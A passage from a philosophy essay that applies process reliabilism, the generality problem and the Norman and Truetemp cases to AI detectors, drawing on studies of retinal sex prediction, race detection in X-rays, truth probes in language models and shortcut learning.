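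If we count all the answers, positive and negative, the detector is right 95% of the time in both clinics. So a reliabilist has to decide whether to assess its answers together or to assess the positive ones separately. Comesaña discusses an example by Jonathan Adler that bears on this choice. A factory makes widgets, of which exactly one in a thousand is defective. Smith ignores his detector and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 99.9% of the time. Jones uses her detector carefully, but it is hard to operate, and she is right only 99.7% of the time. Adler thinks that Jones, when she is right, knows that the widget isn't defective and Smith doesn't, even though Smith's method is more reliable.

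But Smith's method is more reliable only if we count all of Jones's stamps together. If her error rate is the same for good and defective widgets, then out of 1,000 widgets she will on average stamp 999 × 0.997 ≈ 996 good ones "OK", and 1 × 0.003 = 0.003 defective ones. Her "OK" is therefore wrong about three times in a million, compared with once in a thousand for Smith's. This suggests that reliabilists should ask how often a process is right when it gives the answer in question.

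The same reasoning applies to the screening clinic, where a broken detector stuck on "no tumour" would be right 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the working detector. But the working detector's negative answers are right in 9,405 cases out of 9,410, or 99.95%. Nozick's condition also correctly excludes the broken detector, because that detector would have answered "no tumour" even if the patient had had one.

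For a positive answer, the relevant figure is 95% or 16%, depending on which environment counts. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates a user's probability of forming a true belief by relying on a model with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations", but leaves open which situations are relevant. In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Jack Lyons lists several answers reliabilists have given: the environment in which the believer uses the process, normal circumstances, the environment for which the process was designed, or a broad range of possible situations. One motive for looking beyond the environment of use is the thought that a person systematically deceived by a demon could still have justified beliefs.

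For knowledge, the best choice seems to be the environment where the network is used. Suppose we instead measured reliability in the referral clinic, because engineers trained the network on its scans. All 590 positive answers in the screening clinic would then come from a process that counts as right 95% of the time, even though 495 of them are false. It is hard to see how the 95 true ones could be knowledge when the network had no way to tell them from the false ones. This is a practical danger in case A, because doctors usually take biopsies from people they already suspect of having a tumour. A training set labelled only by biopsy will therefore probably contain a much higher proportion of tumours than a screening clinic sees.

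Engineers could make the network take the setting into account. It would then give a patient with a positive result a 16% probability of having a tumour. The network would no longer be unreliable in the screening clinic, but it also wouldn't believe that she has a tumour, which was the belief whose status was in question.

The environment of use still needs boundaries. Lyons asks whether a process counts as reliable here if it works beside these rocks but not a few feet away, and he doesn't think there is an obvious general answer. Statisticians face a similar difficulty, the *reference class problem*, when they choose which group to use to estimate a probability for an individual. Buchholz has examined this problem for deep neural networks. In a hospital, a reasonable starting point is the patients for whom staff actually use the network, though this won't settle every case.

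Process reliabilism and safety can also give different results when a source of error is local. In an example from Goldman, Henry sees a real barn in a region where, unknown to him, nearly everything that looks like a barn is a painted front. Most philosophers judge that Henry is justified but doesn't know that he is looking at a barn. He could easily have looked at a fake, so his belief isn't safe. Lyons argues that his belief is still reliably formed, because he uses the same visual process to recognise silos, tractors and sheds, and the fake barns hardly reduce its overall accuracy.

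A tumour detector may have less protection. A faulty scanner could print the texture from case A on healthy patients' images. If the relevant process is the detector's response to texture, the fault affects nearly everything the process does. If the relevant process is the whole network's classification of scans, and the network finds most tumours by other cues, the fault does less damage. Whether the network is justified would then depend on which process is the relevant one.

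### The generality problem

This is an instance of the *generality problem*. Conee and Feldman introduce it with a woman named Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain that led to this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a *type* of process has one, and these events belong to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, which may be more reliable. And she identified the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), which is usually unreliable. Process reliabilism can't be applied to Smith's belief until someone specifies which type counts.

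Conee and Feldman set three requirements for a solution. It must follow a general principle, because otherwise one could decide whether each belief is justified and then pick a process type to match. The resulting verdicts must be plausible. The principle must also not simply restate another theory of justification, for instance by allowing only two types of process, "believing on good evidence" and "believing on bad evidence".

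The problem is at least as serious for AI systems. Suppose that a language model correctly answers 92% of medical questions, 70% of those about rare diseases, and 98% of those for which a certain internal feature is active. (A *feature* is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers have identified.) The model correctly answers a question about a rare disease while the feature is active. If justification requires a success rate of at least 90%, the answer is justified when classified as an answer to a medical question or as an answer given with the feature active, but unjustified when classified as an answer about a rare disease.

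The three percentages don't determine how often the model is right when the two descriptions are combined, that is, when the question is about a rare disease and the feature is active. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, 1,000 concern rare diseases, the feature is active for 6,000, and only 100 fall into both groups. The model makes 300 errors about rare diseases and 120 errors with the feature active. The 100 answers in the overlap could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy for the combined type could be anything from 0% to 100% and would have to be measured separately.

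One can also narrow the description without limit, adding the language of the question, its length and its exact wording until the type contains only this answer. Since the answer is true, the type has a perfect record, and a false answer would belong to a type with a record of zero, so an answer would be justified exactly when it was true. Lyons reports that Dutant and Olsson showed that this happens to a proposal by James Beebe, who divided processes by every factor that affects the probability of a true belief.

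### Using the categories people already have

People already distinguish seeing, remembering and guessing, and Goldman's first examples relied on such categories. These categories are too broad to determine by themselves whether a belief is justified. As Conee and Feldman note, a hasty glance can justify someone in believing that there is a tree in the yard, but not in believing that it has a certain number of leaves.

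Erik Olsson defends a more refined version in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem* (2016). As Lyons understands it, Olsson starts from the narrowest category that fits the case and then widens it as far as possible without changing whether the category is reliable. Lyons objects that without a limit on how narrow the first category can be, it will contain only the one belief, and a belief will again be justified exactly when it is true. He also thinks Olsson's theory explains how people judge whether a belief is justified, which may differ from whether it is justified.

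A patient might classify the medical model's answer as an answer to a medical question, a specialist as an answer about a rare disease, and an engineer as an answer given with the feature active. Mark Heller accepts this kind of variation and holds that the relevant type of process depends on the context of the person making the judgement. This works when someone has already listed the options. In an example from Conee and Feldman, Jones says that he starts his old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. When he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which process he means.

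But most contexts don't contain such a list, and the person judging may have the wrong process in mind. Conee and Feldman imagine that Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light, and concludes that she doesn't know what it is. In fact she recognised its song. The process Jones had in mind doesn't affect whether Smith knows. Similarly, a specialist's habit of classifying questions by rarity can't make the model's answer unjustified if the model retrieved it by the same dependable process it uses for questions about common diseases.

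### Using the evidence behind the answer

Comesaña proposed in *A well-founded solution to the generality problem* (2006) that the relevant process type is believing a particular proposition on the basis of particular evidence. He later treated reliability as the probability that the proposition is true given the evidence. If the evidence includes other beliefs, those must also be justified.

The proposal works well for the tumour detector. The proposition is that the patient has a tumour and the evidence is the texture, so the relevant figure is the share of patients with the texture who have a tumour. This picks out positive answers, as Adler's case suggested it should. But this application assumes that a texture can be evidence for a network, whereas Comesaña understands evidence as mental states of the believer, such as experiences.

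Comesaña's proposal works less well for the medical model. Suppose the model is asked which gene causes a certain rare disease. The answer never changes, so a belief in the correct answer is true on every occasion, whatever the evidence for it. Even a lucky guess would come from a perfectly reliable type of process. Conee and Feldman raise a version of this objection against another proposal that ties each type to a single belief. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* agrees with Comesaña that the believer's evidence is what matters, but argues that his types are too specific.

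A broader description of the evidence would avoid this. If the model's evidence is just that the feature is active, and the type includes every answer it gives on that basis, the figure is 98%. But then the proposal no longer explains why this description is the right one, so the original problem remains.

Lyons also objects that Comesaña's theory ignores how the believer gets from the evidence to the conclusion. Conee and Feldman's elm tree case shows why this matters. Jones believes, for no good reason, that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the tiny notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. Only elms have that number of notches, so this exact sequence of events always leads to a true belief, but Jones clearly isn't justified.

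Comesaña could reply that Jones relies on an unjustified belief about magic numbers. That reply doesn't work for a network that performs the same arithmetic in its middle layers, since the arithmetic needn't involve any belief about magic numbers. On Comesaña's theory, such a network might be justified where Jones isn't. That may be correct for case A, because training kept the network's calculation because it got the right results, whereas Jones made his up. But a theory that considers only the evidence and the conclusion can't use this difference to explain why the network is justified and Jones isn't.

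Michael Bishop argues that some version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, so the problem gives no special reason to reject reliabilism. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee (2013) responds that one version of the problem is specific to process reliabilism. Even if Bishop is right, his argument doesn't help us decide whether the medical model's answer is justified.

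### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

Lyons's own solution is that two beliefs come from the same process if and only if they result from the same algorithm with the same parameter values. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Looking up the answer in a table, adding repeatedly and using the method taught at school are different algorithms for multiplication, even when the results are the same. A *parameter* is a general variable that affects how the algorithm runs across a wide range of inputs, in a way that psychological laws describe. Examples are how attention is distributed and how sharply a detector is tuned.

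A difference in subject matter alone doesn't make two processes different. Lyons suggests that recognising dogs and recognising cats don't involve separate algorithms if damage to the mechanism for one would inevitably destroy the ability to do the other. So a person who uses a single algorithm to identify birds, and is unknowingly much worse with some species than with others, may be equally justified about all of them. Lyons defends this with the example of someone who "multiplies" by adding. That person gets 2 × 2 right but isn't justified in believing that the answer is 4, because the method usually gives wrong answers.

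On this view, the 70% figure for rare diseases doesn't by itself count against the medical model's answer, because rarity is a fact about the disease. The 98% figure may count in the answer's favour, depending on what the feature does. If the feature has no effect on the answer, as in one version of case B, it isn't a parameter, and the relevant figure may be the overall 92%. If it affects how the model processes all kinds of questions, for example by controlling how much the model relies on stored facts, it is a good candidate for a parameter, and the relevant figure is closer to 98%.

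Rarity might still matter indirectly. Lyons notes that someone may use seven traits to identify a blue jay and only two to identify a crow, which is a difference in parameters. Rare diseases presumably appear in fewer training texts, so the model may have stored less about them or represented them less distinctly. If so, the relevant type is answering from sparse stored information while the feature is active, and its accuracy could be much lower than 98%.

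This reply is the most promising of the three because it makes the choice of process depend on what happens inside the system. However, it relies on a developed science to identify the algorithms and laws. Lyons can draw on cognitive psychology, but the corresponding science of neural networks is young.

### Whether access to the weights helps

In some ways, Lyons's theory is easier to apply to a neural network than to a person. His test involves damaging a mechanism, which is usually only hypothetical for people. In a network, researchers can switch off a group of units, see which abilities disappear, and then restore the units. They can use the same method to test whether a feature affects the network's answers.

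The results may be hard to interpret. Suppose switching off some units lowers accuracy from 70% to 40% on rare diseases and from 94% to 90% on common ones. It isn't clear whether this shows one algorithm or two. If a network relies on thousands of narrow rules, as some researchers think Othello-GPT does, the test might divide its processing into thousands of algorithms, each covering very few cases.

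Access to a model's weights also adds candidate process types. An answer might come from the whole network, from one pathway through it, or from a feature whose activation exceeds a threshold that researchers choose. If researchers search through enough types, some can look highly reliable by chance. Suppose they examine 1,000 features unrelated to accuracy, each active on 50 test questions, in a model that is right 92% of the time. If the model's errors are independent, the probability that it answers at least 49 of a given feature's 50 questions correctly is 0.92⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.08 × 0.92⁴⁹ ≈ 0.083. About 83 of the features would therefore appear to pick out answers that are at least 98% reliable. On new questions, accuracy for those features would fall back to around 92%.

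Researchers should specify the process before they look at its success rate, and then test it on new questions. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) also concludes that reliabilists must describe the process in advance, noting that pretraining, human feedback, document retrieval, tools and prompts all allow different descriptions of how a language model reached an answer. If a medical model searched a database before answering, the relevant process might include both the search and the database, and nobody could assess that process from the weights alone. Specifying the process in advance prevents researchers from choosing one to suit the result, but it doesn't determine which one they should specify.

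A related dispute concerns whether judging an algorithm's reliability requires looking inside it. *Beyond transparency* holds that people can credit an algorithm with reliability from indicators such as sound methods and expert knowledge of the subject, much as they do with a microscope. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises the difficulty that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Both points have some force for the tumour detector. Its internal workings explain why it responds to the texture, but with the same weights, its positive answers are right 95% of the time in the referral clinic and 16% of the time in the screening clinic.

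For the medical model, examining the weights could at least show whether the feature influences the answer and whether the model processes questions about rare diseases differently. If the feature generally influences answers and the model uses the same algorithm and parameters for rare diseases as for others, Lyons's theory supports calling the answer justified. The answer might still not be knowledge. If the model is right only 70% of the time about rare diseases even when the feature is active, it could easily have been wrong on a very similar question, so its answer would fail the safety condition.

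## What experiments show about unusual detectors

The texture detector and the medical model are invented, so we could decide how often they are right. With a real network, researchers have to show that it detects the fact, that people can't, and that it stays accurate when the data change. The best-documented examples come from medical images, where networks have found traits that specialists never thought to look for.

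### Predicting sex from the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, at the back of the eye, to look for signs of disease. Few if any thought that these photographs also showed whether a patient was a man or a woman. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other traits. The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.97. This means that, given one random man and one random woman, they would give the man the higher score for being male about 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

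Poplin and colleagues got the same figure on two groups of new patients. One group came from UK Biobank, a British study whose participants were mostly white and fairly healthy. The other came from EyePACS, a screening service whose patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. The training photographs came from the same two sources, so the test covered new patients but not a new kind of clinic.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues came close to replicating it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). They were clinicians who wrote no code and used an automated platform from Google, with photographs from 84,743 UK Biobank participants. Their network reached an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5%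 of test photographs correctly.

On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. Of these photographs, 108 showed disease at the fovea, the small pit that gives sharp central vision. The network was right about 69.4% of those and 85.4% of the other 144, so nearly all of the drop came from diseased eyes rather than from the change of hospital and camera. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.80 on 135,667 photographs from a larger and more varied group of patients. The detector is real, but its reliability varies too much between groups of patients to be given as a single figure.

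In one of Korot and colleagues' test photographs, the patient's reported sex differed from their genetic sex. The network's answer matched the genetic sex and was scored as an error because the answer key used reported sex. One photograph proves little, since the network's answers differed from the key about one time in seven anyway.

### The search for the cue

To find out what their networks had learned, Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the regions that mattered for each prediction. Ophthalmologists then described the maps without knowing which trait each one was for. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, but this doesn't identify the cue, which could be the disc's size, colour or outline. The maps also came from smaller networks trained for this purpose, so they may not show how the more accurate networks worked.

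Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*) trained a network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. They then studied heat maps and images in which the network had exaggerated "male" or "female" features, and used them to form 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held up again in another 400. Men's blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more nodes (points in a graph of the vessels), and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around men's optic discs was also darker.

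These differences are small. The largest is in the number of nodes, which averaged 349 in men and 333 in women, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the probability that a random man has more nodes than a random woman is Φ(0.3/√2) ≈ 0.58, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the first 100 photographs, the same gap was almost one standard deviation. The second test was necessary because differences found in a small sample tend to be exaggerated by chance.

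Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in about 15 minutes. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists picked the man's eye from a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards they were right 65.9% of the time, and a group of non-experts improved just as much. The AUC measures how often a network would rank such a pair correctly, so the results are directly comparable. Delavari and colleagues' own network had an AUC of 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another, so the lesson gave people much of this network's ability, but left them far below the 0.97 of Poplin and colleagues' networks.

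People have done somewhat better with other measurements. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a statistical model that used vessel angles, optic disc shape and similar features reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. But finding a difference between men's and women's eyes doesn't show that a network relies on it. Delavari and colleagues raise this problem about features chosen from clinical knowledge. It also applies to their own five features, because they verified them by measuring eyes, not by changing the features and observing the network's output.

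### Race in X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social rather than a biological category. They used three large collections of chest X-rays, then checked whether other information about the patients could explain the networks' performance. The figures below are for identifying Black patients.

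| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the collection used in training | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays with bone density information removed | 0.94–0.96 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The cue was also hard to remove. The networks usually performed almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out everything except fine detail, the networks still performed well on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. The team could not isolate any feature responsible for the networks' performance.

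When they trained a network on data in which each racial group had the same distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. Balancing data usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain part of the drop. Still, disease may play a larger part than the low scores for diagnoses alone suggest.

Later work has narrowed down the cue. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, could identify race just from counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which discard all information about where anything is in the picture. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter has since found that technical factors, such as the position in which the X-ray is taken, contribute a great deal.

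This weakens an inference that Gichoya and colleagues drew. Because their networks worked across hospitals, they concluded that the networks probably didn't depend on local differences in how staff imaged patients of different races. But if staff at many hospitals position or expose patients differently by race in the same way, a network can use that difference in all of them. It would then detect race reliably in those hospitals by responding to how staff took the images rather than to the patients' bodies.

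Race was harder to detect in heart ultrasound. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex accurately on data from other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The race predictions seemed to rely on *confounders*, other characteristics that happen to differ between the racial groups in the data.

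### Detectors that arise as by-products

All these networks were trained on labels for the patient's sex or race, so they are closer to case A than to case B, where training for one task also produces a detector for something else. To look for such a detector, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, then froze its weights and trained only a new final layer to predict race from its activations. The AUC was 0.64 on X-rays from the same collection and 0.62 on X-rays from a different one, which is better than chance but far below the 0.97 of networks trained to detect race.

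Training for diagnosis may contribute even less than this suggests. Sutariya and Petersen report that Glocker and colleagues compared diagnostic networks with one trained only on everyday photographs, and found that information about race was about equally available in both. If so, much of the ability to detect race comes from general image processing and from what the new final layer learns from the racial labels.

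Researchers have found stronger by-products in networks trained on mammograms. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, networks trained to measure breast density and then adapted to predict race reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race from the start. However, adapting them meant training the networks themselves further, so they may have learned some of the information about race at that stage.

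Researchers also dispute whether diagnostic networks use information about race. Everyday AI (2024) reports that researchers at MIT found the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between demographic groups in the models that were best at predicting demographics. We would expect this if the models used race as a shortcut. But Sutariya and Petersen note that racial gaps in diagnosis tend to disappear once researchers control for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. Neither finding shows what any particular network does with the information, so the evidence for an accurate case B detector that affects diagnosis is weaker than the headline figures for race suggest.

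### Facts that a language model encodes but doesn't state

The main tool for language models is the probe, which researchers train to detect truth using statements they already know to be true or false. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, adds a constant, and converts the total *s* into a probability that the statement is true, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With two activations of 1.5 and 0.8, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0, the total is 2.2 and the probability is about 0.90. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, not the model's.

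Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes in *Inside-Out* to test whether models encode more facts than they state. They asked three fairly small models roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and measured the model's knowledge of the fact by the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores came either from the model's outputs, such as the probability of producing the answer, or from a probe on its activations.

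One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability that the model produces it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | almost 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | almost 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | almost 0 | 0.002 |

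Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three of these pairs. The probe does so in all eight, which Gekhman and colleagues count as perfect knowledge. Across all the questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answers above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

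This is a weak sense of knowledge. The probe gave "Volvo" a probability of only 0.08 of being correct, and no answer reached 0.5. Outright belief requires settling on an answer, and if the probe's scores reflect the model's confidence at all, the model has not done so. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score also raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers to 23.7%. Accuracy was 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates.

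A probe can succeed because of what it learned in training rather than what the model encodes, especially if the probe is complex or the test resembles its training data. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by using a linear probe and making sure its training data didn't reveal the facts in the test. A probe trained on questions about some people's marriages can't learn from them whom a different person married, so that information must come from the model.

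The information might still be about something other than truth. If "Volvo" often appeared near "bus" in a model's training data, that association could raise the score of "Volvo Buses" even if nothing in the model represents who built the B58. Gekhman and colleagues note that probes which classify single statements may be detecting the model's uncertainty. Their comparison of answers to the same question makes this less likely, but it doesn't rule out an effect of association.

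### Whether truth probes transfer

Levinstein and Herrmann made the more general criticism in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe learns whatever separates the true statements in its training data from the false ones, which could be any of many properties, such as being widely believed. The fall in accuracy on negated sentences, described earlier, is evidence that the probes they tested had learned something other than truth. They also criticised a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. The method looks for a way of reading the activations that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Truth meets this condition, but so does any other feature that always takes opposite values in a sentence and its negation.

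Bürger and colleagues, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), offered an explanation for the failure with negation. They found two relevant directions in the models' activations. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A probe that gives weight *a* to the first direction and *b* to the second computes

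*s* = *at* + *btn* = *t*(*a* + *bn*).

For affirmative sentences the score is *t*(*a* + *b*), so a probe trained only on them can't distinguish the two directions. For negated sentences the score is *t*(*a* − *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, this is always zero and the probe does no better than chance. If *b* is larger, the probe classifies true negated sentences as false and false ones as true. Including negated sentences in the training data lets the probe learn to rely on the first direction.

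Evidence is mixed on whether probes work on subjects they weren't trained on. Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on one set of simple factual statements and found that they worked on others with different topics and structures. They also made models treat false statements as true by altering the activations, which is evidence that the models use the information the probes detect. But Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that probes trained to detect a model's errors on one dataset did not generalise well to others, and concluded that models encode truthfulness in several ways. The two results are compatible, since simple statements may share a marker that answers to harder and more varied questions lack.

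For case C, the most useful test would use statements on which popular opinion is wrong. In ordinary test data, truth and popular opinion nearly always agree, so a probe that detects only one of them would seem to detect both.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In the previous examples, researchers used a label to decide what to look for. They had no such label for AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the program's internal states that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge of chess. They showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

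Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. But if the grandmasters did learn them, the concepts are not just quirks of AlphaZero's internal processing, because people can apply them with brains that work quite differently. The case also resembles case A more than case C, because the rules of chess determine who has won and no human opinion about good play entered AlphaZero's training. As with the retina, a detector that is unusual today may stop being unusual once someone works out how to teach it to people.

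### Detectors that only looked reliable

Some networks have done well in tests by detecting the wrong thing, which researchers call *shortcut learning*. Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital an image came from, partly from metal markers that staff place on patients. Since pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at another, recognising the hospital helped to predict the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on cues such as markings on the image and performed much worse at new hospitals.

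A calculation shows how well a shortcut can do. Suppose a test includes 1,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals, with 300 cases of pneumonia at the first and 20 at the second. A network that recognises only the hospital gives every image from the first a high score and every image from the second a low one. We then pick one sick and one healthy patient at random.

- The sick patient scores higher if they come from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second. The probability is 300/320 × 980/1,680 ≈ 0.547.
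- The two tie if they come from the same hospital. The probability is 300/320 × 700/1,680 + 20/320 × 980/1,680 ≈ 0.427.

Counting ties as half, the AUC is about 0.547 + 0.213 = 0.76, although the network detects nothing about the patients' lungs. Within either hospital, the AUC is exactly 0.5. Gichoya and colleagues ran this kind of check for race and found that networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still performed well.

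### Real features or artefacts

Hospital markings are visible once someone points them out, but a deeper dispute concerns predictive features that people can't see at all. It began with *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer completely. The natural assumption was that the network had malfunctioned.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered pictures so that a trained network would misclassify them, for example by adding a faint pattern to a picture of a dog that made the network answer "cat". They labelled each altered picture with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these pictures alone. To a human, nearly every label was wrong. Yet the new network classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. It could have learned to do so only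 if the faint patterns also occur in unaltered pictures and help to predict what those pictures show.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner responded in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). He accepts that such features may be predictive, but asks whether they are suitable objects of scientific study or artefacts of how these networks process data. Lens flare is an artefact of photography. The bright discs in a photograph taken towards the sun reliably indicate that the sun was near the frame, though they are not objects in the sky. Someone who understood the camera could learn from the discs instead of mistaking them for strange objects.

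An artefact can therefore be a good basis for prediction, which matters for any theory that explains knowledge in terms of reliability. But its reliability depends on the apparatus. If the texture in case A exists only because of how one make of scanner processes images of dense tissue, it may reliably indicate cancer until the hospital replaces the scanner. Delavari and colleagues measured vessels in photographs that had not been used to train their network, so the differences they found between men and women don't depend on the network that suggested them.

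### Telling a stable detector from a shortcut

A cue is a shortcut if its link to the fact breaks when other things change, whether or not people can see the cue. One way to check is to test the system on cases where the cue and the fact don't occur together. Suppose a hospital suspects that the tumour network relies on a mark that one clinic prints on scans. In 10,000 test scans, 9,500 have both the mark and a tumour or have neither, and 500 have one without the other. If the network is right about 98% of the first group and 40% of the second, its overall accuracy is (9,310 + 200)/10,000 = 95.1%. Overall accuracy is high because the scans that reveal the problem are rare, so the hospital has to examine those scans separately.

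This works only for a cue that someone already suspects. Testing at a new hospital requires no such suspicion, and it exposed the problem with the COVID-19 networks. But it can miss a confounder that both hospitals share, as the dispute about race in X-rays shows. An accurate detector may also do worse at a new hospital because the patients are sicker, as happened at Moorfields. The most informative new sites therefore have different equipment and procedures but similar patients.

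Researchers can also match the groups they compare. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* describes networks that predicted sex from retinal images of people with diabetic eye disease. According to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention* (2026), the men and women had similar ages, ethnicities, blood sugar levels and severity of disease. The networks therefore could not have succeeded by detecting differences in those traits, though matching can't rule out a confounder that nobody recorded.

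Removing part of the input tests whether a network needs it. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs before training their diagnostic network. On X-rays from a different collection, the AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. This suggests the network could diagnose about as well with less information about race. When they blacked out almost everything except the lungs, the AUC for race fell further, to 0.566, but the AUC for diagnosis also fell, to 0.696. The second result is ambiguous because the blacked-out areas may have contained real signs of disease, or the artificial edges may have given the network a new shortcut that failed on the other collection.

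## Reliable believers who seem not to know

Suppose a detector has passed checks like these, so it is reliable and doesn't depend on a shortcut. According to process reliabilism, its answers are then justified unless something defeats them. Critics reply that this makes justification too easy to get, because we can imagine people who are just as reliable but whose beliefs still don't seem to be knowledge.

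### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour introduced the best-known of these believers, Norman, in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having the power himself. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, the belief simply appears, with nothing like a perception accompanying it.

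BonJour fills in the story in two ways, in passages that Nagel quotes. In the first, Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, and would stop believing that the President is in New York if he lost confidence in his power. He has no evidence for the power, so his belief about the President depends on an irrational belief about his power. In the second, Norman doesn't believe that he is clairvoyant. As far as he can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is, and BonJour thinks he should treat the belief as a hunch and give it up.

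Keith Lehrer (1990) replaced the psychic power with a machine. A surgeon implants a small device in the head of a man named Truetemp without his knowledge. The device measures the temperature accurately and causes him to think of the result. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. The device also makes him accept the thoughts without reflection. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer asks whether he knows this and answers, "Surely not."

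The talking thermometer seemed to lack knowledge because it had no beliefs. Truetemp is in effect the same thermometer with a believer attached, so if he lacks knowledge too, something else must be missing. The argument runs as follows:

1. A reliable process produced the belief.
2. Nothing defeats the belief.
3. The belief is not justified, or at least is not knowledge.
4. So a belief can come from a reliable process, with nothing to defeat it, and still not be justified, or not be knowledge.

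BonJour concludes that Norman's belief is unjustified, while Lehrer concludes only that Truetemp doesn't know. A reliabilist about justification can accept Lehrer's conclusion, because a justified belief can fall short of knowledge, as Henry's did when he saw the one real barn among the fakes.

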